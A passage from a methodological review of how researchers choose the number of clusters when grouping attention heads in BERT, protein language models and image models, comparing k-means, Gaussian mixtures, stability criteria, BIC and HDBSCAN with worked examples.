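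With k = 2, k-means can group the nine evenly spaced points from 1 to 9 as 1–4 and 5–9. With k = 3, the best groups are 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, so the new middle group combines one point from the old left group with two from the old right group. If the points instead lie at 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 16, 17 and 18, the best two groups are 1–3 and 11–18, and going to k = 3 only splits the larger group at the gap between 13 and 16.

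### Cross-tables and cluster trees

The simplest check is a cross-table, with a row for each old group and a column for each new one. Each cell holds the number of heads in both groups. The table below shows a hypothetical case with the group sizes from BERT. In this case, going to k = 5 splits the 131 dense-and-vertical heads into groups of 66 and 65, and no other head moves.

| Group at k = 4 | A | B | C | D | E |
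|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 0 | 102 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense-and-vertical | 0 | 0 | 66 | 65 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 |

Every column has a single non-zero entry, so the partitions are nested, with each new k-means group lying entirely within one old group.

For a longer range of k, *Clustering trees* (Zappia and Oshlack, 2018) combines the cross-tables into one diagram. The diagram has a layer for each k and a node for each cluster, and a line joins two clusters in neighbouring layers if they share members. Each line has an "in-proportion", the share of the higher-k cluster's members that come from the lower-k cluster. If all of them come from that one cluster, the in-proportion is 1.

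Zappia and Oshlack tested the diagram on simulated data with 100 variables, raising k from 1 to 8. In uniform noise and in data with a single cluster, new clusters formed out of several existing ones and many points switched branches. Clear branches appeared as they added real clusters to the data. They also used a classic data set of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. One of the two clusters at k = 2 stayed the same up to k = 5, and the other split cleanly in two at k = 3. At k = 4 and 5, new clusters formed from members of several branches, which can indicate that k is too high. Zappia and Oshlack add that the diagram alone is not enough to choose k.

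The tree can also help explain a poor stability score. *Molecular and spatial transcriptomic classification of midbrain dopamine neurons* describes plotting clusters of neurons at ten resolutions to see whether the less stable clusters were merging with one neighbouring cluster or splitting between two.

Some heads may change groups only because the fits started from different centres. A researcher should therefore first measure how much two fits with the same k disagree, then check whether changing k moves more heads than that.

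### Measuring how much has changed

Let $C$ be the old partition of $n$ heads and $C'$ the new one. Write $n_{ij}$ for the number of heads in both old group $i$ and new group $j$, $a_i$ for the size of old group $i$, and $b_j$ for the size of new group $j$. The adjusted Rand index works with pairs of heads:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

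The first sum counts the pairs that share a group in both partitions, and $E$ is the number of such pairs expected by chance given the group sizes.

In the example, 19,891 pairs of heads share a group at k = 4. At k = 5 this falls to 15,601, all of which also shared a group before. The chance level $E$ is about 4,220, so the index is

$$\frac{15{,}601-4{,}220}{17{,}746-4{,}220}\approx 0.84$$

The index is about a sixth below 1 only because the split separated pairs of heads that had been in the same group. A low index between partitions with different k is therefore not in itself a sign of instability.

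Two conditional entropies separate the effects that the index mixes together:

$$H(C'\mid C)=-\sum_{ij}\frac{n_{ij}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{ij}}{a_i},\qquad H(C\mid C')=-\sum_{ij}\frac{n_{ij}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{ij}}{b_j}$$

$H(C'\mid C)$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, about a head's new group given its old group. $H(C\mid C')$ is the average uncertainty about its old group given its new one, and it is zero exactly when every new group lies within a single old group. Their sum is the variation of information, which *Comparing clusterings* (Meilă, 2007) describes as the information lost and gained in changing from one partition to the other.

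For the clean split, $H(C\mid C')$ is zero. $H(C'\mid C)$ is about 0.34 bits, because 131 of the 384 heads are in the old group that splits almost evenly in two. The table compares this with two other ways of going from four groups to five. In the first, the new group is made up of 11 heads from each of the old four. The second uses the best partitions of 384 points spread evenly along a line.

| Change from k = 4 to k = 5 | Adjusted Rand index | $H(C'\mid C)$ | $H(C\mid C')$ | Variation of information |
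|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group splits into 66 and 65 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| New group takes 11 heads from each old group | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Points spread evenly along a line | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 1.37 |

The index is 0.84 both for a clean split and for a group made from pieces of all four types, and only the entropies distinguish the two cases. On the evenly spread line, all the borders move when k rises from four to five, and both entropies are large.

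The index also depends on parts of the partition that do not change. Meilă calls such measures non-local in an earlier paper, *Comparing Clusterings* (2005). If the 253 other heads formed one group instead of three, the same split of the 131 would score 0.88 rather than 0.84. Splitting the 51 vertical heads in half, with the other groups as they are in BERT, would score 0.98. The variation of information is local, so it is 0.34 bits for the split of the 131 heads however the others are grouped.

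The entropies have their own weakness, because they are not corrected for chance. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* reports that the average value of such measures for random partitions is not constant, and that it tends to vary more when there are few points per cluster. At the extreme, when every head has its own cluster in $C'$, $H(C\mid C')$ is zero for any partition $C$. A small value at k = 10 on 100 heads is therefore weaker evidence of stability than the same value at k = 5 on 384 heads.

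Nesting can also occur without real groups. On the evenly spread line, the best border for k = 2 is at the midpoint, and the best borders for k = 4 are at the quarter points, which include the midpoint, so the four groups nest perfectly inside the two. The reshuffling only appears at k = 3, so the comparison should use every value of k in the range.

### The elbow and the silhouette

Cross-tables show how partitions relate, but researchers usually choose k with a score. The elbow rule plots the k-means error against k and picks the k where the steep curve flattens, on the assumption that separating real groups reduces the error much more than splitting a real group does. The rule works when the groups are compact and far apart.

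But the curve bends for almost any data. For the nine evenly spaced points, the lowest error falls by 45 from k = 1 to k = 2, then by 9, 2.5 and 1.5 as k rises to 5. The elbow is at k = 2 or perhaps 3, even though the points form no groups.

Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, shows similar curves for several artificial data sets, including uniform noise and a single bell-shaped cloud. He also tried about seven published formulas for finding the elbow automatically, and all of them gave at least three clusters for both the noise and the single cloud. For the single cloud, one formula's result rose from 3 clusters to 21 when he raised the largest k in the plot from 10 to 25. This happens because the horizontal axis is a count and the vertical axis is a squared distance, so angles on the plot have no natural meaning, and stretching either axis can move the apparent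 bend.

The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. If $a_i$ is the average distance from point $i$ to the other members of its cluster, and $b_i$ is its average distance to the members of the closest other cluster, then

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a score near 0 means it lies between two clusters. The researcher averages the scores over all points and picks the k with the highest average. Unlike the error, the average does not automatically improve as k grows.

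The silhouette is higher when clusters are compact and far apart compared with their width. It has no value for k = 1, so it cannot show that the data form a single group. For the nine evenly spaced points it is 0.54 at k = 2, 0.47 at k = 3 and 0.40 at k = 4 (using the groups 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–9), so it clearly peaks at two groups even though the points have no such groups. It was highest at four clusters on Schubert's uniform noise and at three on his single cloud.

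Both scores can help compare values of k once there is separate evidence of groups, but an elbow or a silhouette peak does not provide that evidence.

### Looking for stable groups inside the groups

A partition that merges real groups can still be stable, so *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) proposes requiring both that the partition is stable and that no group in it has a stable partition of its own. If k is too small, some group contains two real ones, and clustering that group again will find them every time.

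Their criterion, which they call Stadion, works as follows:

1. Cluster the data into k groups. This is the reference partition.
2. Add random noise to the features of every point and cluster again. Repeat this several times, and average the agreement with the reference. This average is the between-cluster stability.
3. Take each group separately, cluster it into 2, 3 and more parts, and measure the stability of those partitions in the same way. Average over the numbers of parts, then over the groups, weighting each by its size. This is the within-cluster stability.
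4. Subtract:

$$\mathrm{Stadion}(k)=\mathrm{Stab}_{\text{between}}(k)-\mathrm{Stab}_{\text{within}}(k)$$

They measure agreement with the adjusted Rand index. Nesting is not a problem here because the partitions they compare have the same k. They also repeat the calculation at increasing noise levels, up to the one where k = 1 scores best, so they do not have to choose a single level.

The criterion can give k = 1, and it did so on all five artificial data sets without clusters, which included uniform noise and a single bell-shaped cloud in two and ten dimensions.

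Mourer and colleagues add noise instead of resampling because they found that resampling often changes the data too little. In one of their examples, the data are two elongated bell-shaped clouds, which k-means separates almost perfectly with k = 2. With k = 4, it cuts through the dense middle of the clouds. Yet k = 4 was the most stable, followed by k = 6, in a test that splits the data into halves and transfers labels between them. In a test based on subsamples, k = 6 came first and k = 4 second. With added noise, only k = 2 was stable. Guan and colleagues also fitted k-means to random halves, so the stability they found for BERT at k = 4 could in principle come from cutting two real groups into four slices.

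In a larger comparison, Mourer and colleagues used 73 artificial data sets with known clusters. For k-means, two versions of Stadion found the right k in 50 and 56 of them. The silhouette found it in 46, the halving test in 45 and the subsampling test in 20. The advantage is modest, and a distance-based score called Wemmert-Gançarski found the right k in 53. Mourer and colleagues put more weight on how closely the chosen partition matches the true one, and a version of Stadion ranked first on that measure. However, they had selected data sets on which the algorithms can find good partitions, and nobody knows whether attention heads are that kind of data.

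Applying the criterion to BERT would take little computation, but the groups are small. Mourer and colleagues warn that small clusters can give unstable results simply because each part has few points. Dividing the 51 vertical heads into ten parts would leave about five in each, so it would make sense to look for only two to five parts.

### Three, four and five groups in BERT

Guan and colleagues report, without figures, that the result at k = 5 is stable. This could still be consistent with the claim of four types. If BERT's heads form four well-separated groups of the reported sizes, k-means with k = 5 has to split one of them. In theory this lowers stability, but with so few heads the drop may be too small to notice.

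For a rough estimate, assume that k-means always cuts the group of 131 heads in half, and that these heads vary evenly along one direction. Each fit to a random half of the data then has about 33 heads on each side of the cut. By the same reasoning as for the line of 384 points, the border's position has a standard deviation of 0.025 of the group's length, and two fits place it about 0.028 apart on average. They would assign fewer than four of the 131 heads differently on average, and so agree on about 99% of all 384 heads, even though k is too large and the border splits a real group. If the heads in the group follow a bell curve instead, the agreement is still about 98%.

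Agreement falls sharply only if the fits split different groups. If one fit splits the 131 dense-and-vertical heads in half and another splits the 102 diagonal heads in half, the two fits agree on 268 heads, or 70%, when their clusters are matched as well as possible. A stable result at k = 5 therefore means k-means made roughly the same extra split each time. This would happen if there were a fifth real group, but also if one of four real groups were much more spread out than the rest, or if all the heads formed a single uneven cloud.

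So stability at k = 5 does not refute the claim of four separate groups. However, agreement at k = 4 is a little low for well-separated groups. Guan and colleagues report 94 to 96% agreement between fits to halves of the heads, but it would be close to 100% if every border between clusters ran through a gap and k-means always found the same solution.

A cross-table of the three partitions would be more informative. If the heads form four separate groups, k = 3 should merge two whole types, k = 5 should split one, and almost no other heads should move. If they form a continuous range, the borders within it should shift each time k changes.

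Guan and colleagues remark that people could not tell the patterns apart at k = 3 and k = 5, which gives a slight hint about whether the clusters nest. Nesting would explain the result at k = 5, since the two halves of a split group should look alike. The result at k = 3 is harder to explain by nesting, because merging two readable types should leave the other two as readable as before. Their report leaves open whether the heads reshuffled or they rejected the whole partition because of one mixed group.

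### Three groups in two protein models

Pomerants and colleagues document their choice of k more fully, and they made it for two models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. Both are transformers trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small differences, and Pomerants and colleagues wanted to know how the models use one copy to fill a gap in the other.

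They first estimated how much each head and every other component of each model affects the prediction in this task, and kept the heads that were consistently selected as important across repeated runs. This left 149 of 1,152 heads in ESM-3 and 102 of 648 in ESM-C. They then ran k-means on the nine features for every k from 2 to 10.

| Type at k = 3 | Typical behaviour | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|---|
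| Relative-position | Attends at a fixed distance | 99 | 62 |
| Amino-acid-biased | Attends to particular amino acids | 43 | 28 |
| Induction | Attends to the matching place in the other copy | 7 | 12 |

The elbow was at k = 3 in both models. The silhouette was highest at k = 3 in ESM-3 but at k = 2 in ESM-C, where k = 3 came close. Pomerants and colleagues then inspected the clusters and found that k = 2 tended to merge the relative-position heads with the amino-acid-biased ones. They chose k = 3 for both models because of the elbows and because its groups were easier to interpret. (They also ran a significance test on the finished clusters, which raises a separate problem.)

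The description of k = 2 suggests that the groups are nested, which makes the disagreement between the two scores less serious. If the merger is exact, choosing two or three groups changes only the level of detail, and the induction heads form the same group either way. The adjusted Rand index would be very misleading here, because an exact merger with the sizes above scores only 0.20 between k = 2 and k = 3 in ESM-3 and 0.36 in ESM-C, although no head has crossed from one group to another. The index is this low because the merged group holds more than 85% of the heads in each model, so most pairs of heads would share a group by chance.

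It is less clear how the clusters change above k = 3, because Pomerants and colleagues report only the scores there. In ESM-3, 13 of the 43 amino-acid-biased heads also focus unusually sharply when they process repeated segments, compared with 3 of 28 in ESM-C. These 13 might form a subtype or be the upper end of a continuous range. Clustering with k = 4 and checking whether they split off together would help to decide.

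The agreement between k = 3 and the human descriptions is also weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as in BERT. Pomerants and colleagues had already identified three kinds of behaviour by eye and designed several of the features to measure them. Three clusters that match these behaviours show that the features measure what they were meant to, but are less informative about whether there is a fourth kind that nobody noticed or whether any heads fall between the types.

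### Choosing k for display, or avoiding the choice

Some researchers choose k mainly to make a readable figure. One taxonomy of heads in open language models, including the Qwen3 family, uses the heads' weights instead of attention tables. It multiplies together the weight matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, then records how the squared singular values of the product are distributed. These values show how strongly the head responds along its different directions. K-means then sorts the heads by the shape of this distribution, with k set to 6 because six groups gave a clearer plot.

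Sorting the curves into six groups is a reasonable way to summarise them, but it doesn't show that there are six types. The average curve in each group closely follows a gamma distribution, which is bell-like with a long tail, but this isn't evidence for six types either. If the shapes varied continuously, dividing them into five or eight neighbouring groups could produce averages that fit just as well.

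Książek and colleagues group the heads of two image models, one with 72 heads and one with 144, into both two and four clusters. In the smaller model, most heads in the last few layers form a separate group with two clusters, but with four that group shrinks to the last two or three layers. This could be a late type splitting into subtypes, or a border moving along a gradual change from early to late layers. They also report a smooth transition between consecutive layers, which makes the gradual change plausible. A cross-table that included three clusters would help distinguish the two explanations, since four clusters can fit neatly inside two even when heads are spread evenly along a line.

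*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* avoids setting k by using hierarchical clustering, which starts with each head in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Merging stops when the average distance between groups exceeds 0.50, where distance is one minus the correlation between two heads' attention profiles. The number of groups therefore depends on the data and can differ between models, but it also depends on the chosen threshold, and a stricter one would produce more groups. Nesting is uninformative here because the groups at a stricter threshold always lie inside those at a looser one.

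### Whether people can read the groups

Human judgement played a part in the final choice of k for both BERT and the protein models. Schubert considers this unavoidable. He writes that cluster analysis has no optimal solution, that it can produce several interesting ones, and that the user decides what counts as interesting. One of his artificial data sets has 25 overlapping clusters, and he considers both the full 25 and a coarser division into eight useful.

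If the aim is a convenient vocabulary for heads, readability is the right criterion, because researchers can't do much with a fifth type that nobody can describe. Human judgement can also draw on knowledge that isn't in the scores. Researchers had already described induction heads and fixed-distance heads in text models, so Pomerants and colleagues had a reason from outside their data to keep those two types separate.

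Readability is weak evidence that the groups are separate. Everyone understands the clothing sizes small, medium and large, but body sizes vary continuously. Likewise, if heads ranged continuously from dense to vertical, clustering would still give readable groups at the two ends and a readable mixture in the middle, for which "dense-and-vertical" is a natural name.

Failing to interpret a group is also weak evidence that the group isn't real. Guan and colleagues judged the groups by eye from heatmaps, but their features measure attention to the comma and to the full stop separately. Two groups that differed mainly in which of these they attended to would both show vertical stripes and look much the same, though the difference might still matter to how the model works.

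The judgement in these studies was also not blind, because the researchers knew which patterns earlier work had described and which heads k-means had grouped together. A fairer test would ask people who have not seen the clustering to sort a mixed set of heatmaps into three, four and five groups in turn, and compare their groups with the k-means partitions. If they matched the partition much more accurately at k = 4 than at the other values, after correcting for guessing being easier with fewer groups, that would be quantitative evidence that four clusters are the easiest to interpret. Repeating the test with groups made by slicing a continuous range would show how much of that accuracy is possible without separate types.

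## Agreement between k-means and Gaussian mixtures

Guan and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian mixture to BERT's heads and report "similar results". If two algorithms that work on different principles divide the heads the same way, the division is less likely to be an artifact of either one. However, k-means is a limiting case of a Gaussian mixture, and Guan and colleagues do not report the settings that determine how far the two methods differ.

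### How a Gaussian mixture works

The k bell-shaped distributions in a Gaussian mixture are called components. Together they give the density of heads at a point $x$:

$$p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the weight of component $j$, the share of heads that come from it, and $\mu_j$ is its centre. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$ describes how widely the component spreads along each feature and which features vary together.

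The usual fitting method, expectation-maximisation, starts from a guess at these quantities and alternates between two steps.

1. The expectation step computes the probability that head $i$ came from component $j$:

$$t_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x_i\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\,\mathcal{N}(x_i\mid\mu_l,\Sigma_l)}$$

2. The maximisation step re-estimates every component from all $n$ heads, counting each head in proportion to its probability:

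$$\pi_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_{ij},\qquad \mu_j=\frac{\sum_i t_{ij}x_i}{\sum_i t_{ij}},\qquad \Sigma_j=\frac{\sum_i t_{ij}(x_i-\mu_j)(x_i-\mu_j)^{T}}{\sum_i t_{ij}}$$

No round of these steps makes the data less likely under the model. Like k-means, the method can stop at a local optimum. The researcher gets a partition by assigning each head to its most probable component.

### k-means as a limiting case

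Suppose all components have equal weights and the same spherical covariance $\sigma^2 I$, so that each is a round ball of the same size. The weights and the normalising constants cancel, which leaves

$$t_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(-\lVert x_i-\mu_l\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

The most probable component is now the one with the nearest centre. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the probabilities move closer to 0 or 1. For centres at 0 and 4, a point at 1.5 belongs to the first with probability 0.88 when $\sigma^2=1$ and 0.9997 when $\sigma^2=0.25$. In the limit, the expectation step assigns each head entirely to its nearest centre and the maximisation step moves each centre to the mean of its heads, as in k-means.

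Agreement between k-means and a mixture of equal, round components is therefore weak evidence, since both methods assume the same kind of group and will make the same mistakes. Agreement is stronger evidence if the mixture allows long, tilted or unequal groups and still produces the k-means partition. scikit-learn's *GaussianMixture*, a standard Python implementation, offers four types of covariance. The table gives the number of parameters each type needs for four components and BERT's 21 features.

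| Covariance type | Shape of the components | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | Round, each with its own size | 91 |
| Diagonal | Each with its own spread along every feature, but no tilt | 171 |
| Tied | Any shape and tilt, but the same for all | 318 |
| Full | Each with its own shape and tilt | 1,011 |

K-means itself only fits the 84 coordinates of its four centres.

### Fitting a mixture to 384 heads

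The full covariance type gives the strongest test, but BERT-large has too few heads for it. Each component has 252 parameters, 21 for the coordinates of its centre and $21\times 22/2=231$ for the distinct entries in its covariance matrix. Four components and three free weights make 1,011 parameters, to be estimated from 384 heads. The smallest k-means group, the vertical type, has about 51 heads, far fewer than the 252 parameters of a single component.

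The fit also fails without some adjustment. Each head's 21 features sum to one, so their sum has zero variance in any group of heads. Every full covariance matrix is therefore singular, with no inverse and a determinant of zero. The Gaussian density then cannot be computed, because its formula uses the inverse and divides by the square root of the determinant.

One remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of each matrix. scikit-learn adds $10^{-6}$ by default, which hardly affects a feature that varies by 0.05 from head to head but inflates the spread of one that varies by 0.001. Another remedy is to drop one feature, since the other 20 determine it. This reduces the parameter count to 923. The choice of which feature to drop affects the fit with spherical or diagonal covariances, but not with full ones.

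A third remedy is to replace the shares with log-ratios, where each log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of a share to a reference share. This changes which heads count as similar, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 becomes as large as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2. It also requires a rule for shares of zero. A researcher who uses log-ratios should rerun k-means on them too, because otherwise differences between the two sets of clusters could come from the change of features as well as the change of algorithm.

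Even after one of these adjustments, a full covariance matrix estimated from so few heads fits those heads too closely. Take a component fitted to 51 heads in 20 dimensions, and measure squared distance from its centre in units of the fitted spread. For the 51 heads the average is exactly 20, whatever the data. For a new head from the same bell-shaped distribution, the expected value is

$$\frac{(51+1)\times 20}{51-20-2}\approx 36$$

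The density falls by a factor of $e$ for every 2 units of squared distance, so a difference of 16 units lowers it by a factor of about 3,000. So a head that starts in the group looks far more typical of it than a head that starts outside, even when the two are equally typical.

By default, scikit-learn fits a Gaussian mixture once, starting from a k-means partition. With full covariances and small groups, expectation-maximisation may then leave most heads in the clusters k-means assigned them to. Part of the agreement between the two methods would then come from the starting point. A fairer comparison would start the mixture from many random positions.

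Guan and colleagues do not report their software, the covariance type, how they handled the singular matrices, how they initialized the fits, or how they measured similarity. The only reference they give for the method is a mathematical paper on the moments of Gaussian mixtures. They offer the similar results as a reason for using four clusters, but do not say whether they chose the number of components separately for the mixture or set it to four again. If they set it to four, the similar results could support the borders between the groups but not the number of groups.

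For comparison, *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe*, a study of monkeys' brains, reports these details for a Gaussian mixture with 25 features. It used diagonal covariances, added $10^{-5}$ to each diagonal, and ran 500 fits for each number of components from 2 to 30.

### Four cases where agreement can mislead

The table compares k-means with a full-covariance mixture on four simple kinds of data, with large samples and k = 2.

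| Data | Separate groups | k-means | Mixture | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long parallel strips | 2 | Cuts both strips in half | Separates the strips | 50% |
| A tight group beside a wide one | 2 | Gives part of the wide group to the tight one | Mostly separates them | 94% |
| One skewed group | 1 | Splits off the tail | Splits off the tail | Usually high |
| Points spread evenly along a line | None | Cuts at the midpoint | Cuts at the midpoint | About 100% |

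The agreement is lowest for the two strips, although they are plainly separate. Suppose each strip is 10 units long and 1 wide, and their centre lines are 3 apart. Giving each strip its own cluster lowers the average squared distance to the nearest centre by $3^2/4=2.25$, but cutting both strips halfway along their length lowers it by $10^2/16=6.25$, so k-means cuts them. It does this whenever the strips are more than twice as long as the distance between their centre lines. A mixture with equal, round components would make the same cut and agree with k-means almost perfectly.

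BERT's types could have this shape because, without rescaling, attention to the separator can vary much more than attention to a single distance window. If two types of head both varied widely in how much they attend to the separator, k-means might group heads by that amount instead of by type.

The second case has two equally large bell-shaped groups on a line, one centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other at 5 with a standard deviation of 2. K-means places the border between them at about 2.9 and assigns 14.5% of the wide group to the tight one. The mixture allows for the difference in spread, so it places the border at 1.25 and misassigns only 3% of the wide group. The two methods still agree on 94% of all points, because nearly all the disagreement is inside the wide group. An overall score such as the adjusted Rand index does not show this concentration, so a cross-table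 should accompany it.

Attention features are likely to be skewed, since they cannot fall below zero and a few heads may give far more attention than the rest to a token such as the comma. A skewed group has a crowded peak and a long tail on one side. A single bell curve fits it badly, so a Gaussian mixture covers the peak with a narrow component and the tail with a wide one. K-means also tends to put the tail in a separate cluster, because the points there are far from the group's mean. The two methods may disagree about where the tail begins, but they agree on most of the points.

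On the evenly spread line, k-means and the Gaussian mixture both place the border at the midpoint because of symmetry. If BERT's dense, dense-and-vertical and vertical heads form a continuous range, a mixture could likewise divide it in much the same places as k-means.

K-means and Gaussian mixtures can also disagree widely on real data with known groups. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Stacked unsupervised learning with a network architecture found by supervised meta-learning*, used UMAP to place images of handwritten digits in two dimensions, then clustered the points into ten groups. Compared with the true digits, k-means had an error of 17.9% and a Gaussian mixture 3.6%. K-means merged some digits and split others, probably because the clouds of points were not round.

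The errors are minimal matching distances, which obey the triangle inequality, so the two partitions must differ on at least 14.3% of the images. That disagreement is no evidence against ten groups of digits, since the ten digits are real and the mixture largely found them. The mixture's advantage also depends on the embedding: Luther and Seung cite another team whose mixture had an error of 17.5% when UMAP had reduced the images to ten dimensions instead of two. (UMAP also distorts distances, so clouds in its plots need not be clouds in the original data.)

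### Why the number of components is not the number of clusters

A mixture has one advantage over k-means: it assigns a probability to the data, so researchers can compare values of k with standard statistical criteria. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. In the form used by Baudry, Raftery and colleagues (2010), in *Combining Mixture Components for Clustering*, it is

$$\mathrm{BIC}(k)=\log p(x\mid\hat\theta_k)-\frac{\nu_k}{2}\log n$$

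The first term is the log-likelihood of the best fit with k components, and $\nu_k$ is the number of parameters. The researcher picks the k with the highest value. Unlike the silhouette, BIC can pick k = 1.

However, a mixture scores better on BIC when it approximates the density of the data well. If a group is not bell-shaped, two or more components may approximate it better than one, and selecting the number of components by BIC will then count that group more than once. In one example from Baudry and colleagues, 200 points came from two groups, a square of uniform density and a round bell-shaped cloud. With equal, round components, BIC selected five.

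More data can make this worse. In *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?*, Grün, Malsiner-Walli and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2021) simulated one-dimensional data from two sources, one with four bell-shaped groups of unequal spread and one with four flat groups. They drew 100 data sets of 1,000 points from each. For the bell-shaped groups, BIC always chose four components if their variances could differ, but between six and twelve if the variances had to be equal. For the flat groups, it chose between five and nine even when the variances could differ. With only 100 points, it typically chose four for the flat groups, because there was too little data to justify more components.

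BERT has the opposite problem if the covariances are full. With one feature dropped, each extra component adds 231 parameters, including its weight, and the BIC penalty for them is $\tfrac{231}{2}\log 384\approx 687$ units of log-likelihood. Suppose we compare one component with two for a pair of groups that have 96 heads each and the same shape. By a rough calculation, the groups would have to be about 70 standard deviations apart before two components had the better BIC, even after allowing for the better fit that extra parameters bring by chance. With a tied covariance, the penalty for an extra component is only 62 units, and about four standard deviations would be enough.

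A difference in spread is much easier to detect with BIC. If two groups of 96 heads had the same centre but tenfold different variances in all 20 dimensions, the gain from a second component would be about 930, well over the penalty of 687. BIC would then favour two components, one for a tight core and one for the more scattered heads around it, even with no gap between them.

So if Guan and colleagues did use BIC, the number of clusters it selected could depend more on the covariance type than on how many kinds of head there are. A result of four would be much stronger evidence if several covariance types led to it than if only one did.

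### Merging components into clusters

One response is to let BIC choose the number of components, then merge those that overlap. Baudry and colleagues measure overlap with the entropy of the membership probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Ent}=-\sum_{i}\sum_{j}t_{ij}\log t_{ij}$$

A head split evenly between two components adds 0.69 to this sum, while a head with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 adds only 0.06. Merging those two components adds their probabilities together, so the evenly split head then contributes nothing. The procedure repeatedly merges the pair whose merger lowers the entropy most, until a single cluster remains.

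In Baudry and colleagues' main example, 600 points came from six components, four of which formed two crosses, so the points look like four clusters. BIC correctly selected six components, and merging the arms of each cross gave the four clusters, with three points in the wrong cluster. When they allowed only diagonal covariances, BIC selected ten components, but merging these down to four gave almost the same clusters. The shape allowed for the components can therefore affect the merged clusters less than it affects the number of components BIC selects.

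Merging components by overlap also works better than merging those whose centres are close. In another test, the true groups were a thick three-dimensional cross and a pillar. Merging by entropy recovered them in 95 of 100 data sets, while two versions of an older method that applied k-means to the centres did so in 19 and 33.

It is hard to decide when to stop merging. Merging regroups the components without changing the fitted density, so the likelihood is the same at every step and can't be used to choose a stopping point. Baudry and colleagues suggest looking for an elbow in the entropy or using knowledge of the subject. In the example with ten diagonal components, their automatic elbow rule gave six clusters, while the two solutions that looked sensible had eight and four.

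They had better guidance for a blood sample of 9,083 cells, because an earlier manual analysis had suggested six cell populations of interest. BIC selected 12 components. Merging these down to nine clusters kept all six populations, but merging to eight lost one. Attention heads have no comparable list of known populations.

*Model-based Clustering* (2018), a review, lists several other rules for merging components, including ones based on whether the merged group would have a single peak and how often points from one component would be misclassified as belonging to another. *Turtle shell clustering* (2026) includes a merging step because its starting procedure can divide a dense region into several small clusters.

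But *Mixture Model Averaging for Clustering* (2012) reports experiments in which merging did worse than fitting components with more flexible shapes from the start. *Parsimonious Skew Mixture Models for Model-Based Clustering and Classification* (2013) also notes that merging does not improve agreement with the true groups if the mixture has no more components than there are groups. A mixture with full covariances fitted to 384 heads could well have that few components.

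Merging components would directly test whether BERT's dense, dense-and-vertical and vertical heads form a continuous range. If they do, their components should overlap and merge early, while the diagonal component stays separate for longer. The test needs a simple covariance type, because full matrices fit small groups so closely that membership probabilities move towards 0 and 1, which hides overlap. *clustCombi*, by Baudry, Raftery and Scrucca, implements the procedure in R, so the test would take little work.

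### Density-based clustering

K-means and mixtures both assign every head to some group. HDBSCAN, a density-based method, looks for crowded regions separated by sparse ones and can leave points unassigned. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each point, find the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, where the user chooses m. This distance is large in sparse regions.
2. Define the distance between two points as the largest of their ordinary distance and the two values from step 1.
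3. Link all pairs closer than some threshold, then lower the threshold so that the linked points break into pieces.
4. Treat a break as a split only if at least two of the pieces reach a minimum size. Points in smaller pieces drop out as noise.
5. Keep the pieces that last over a long range of thresholds, with more weight for larger ones.

If no split occurs, the standard settings label every point as noise and return no cluster. This happens with the nine evenly spaced points from 1 to 9, with m = 1 and a minimum size of three. The interior points all lose their links at the same threshold, so the line never breaks into two pieces of at least three points each.

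The user no longer sets k, but the other settings can still determine the number of groups. With the same minimum size, HDBSCAN finds three clusters in the points 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 16, 17 and 18 when m = 1, but only two when m = 2, with 11 to 18 in one cluster.

If HDBSCAN found the same four groups in BERT over a wide range of settings and left few heads unassigned, that would be better evidence of gaps between them than agreement between k-means and a Gaussian mixture. Failure to find them would be harder to interpret, because dense regions are difficult to detect with so few heads.

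Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used HDBSCAN for a different purpose in *DeAR*, which studied attention heads in the last four layers of the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They gave each head a ranked list of phrases describing what it responds to, such as "Image with a red color". They then converted the phrases to vectors with a language model and clustered the vectors with HDBSCAN. This produced 12 groups of phrases, from which they selected five: colour, shape, texture, object and location.

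The clusters are therefore groups of phrases, not of heads. To classify the heads, Ma and colleagues assigned each of a head's phrases to the nearest concept and computed the entropy of the share of phrases in each concept. A head whose phrases all concern colour has zero entropy, and one whose phrases are spread over many concepts has high entropy. They call low-entropy heads attribute heads, high-entropy heads generalization heads, and those in between mixed heads. These three types divide a continuous scale, and the HDBSCAN result does not show whether the heads gather at particular points on it.

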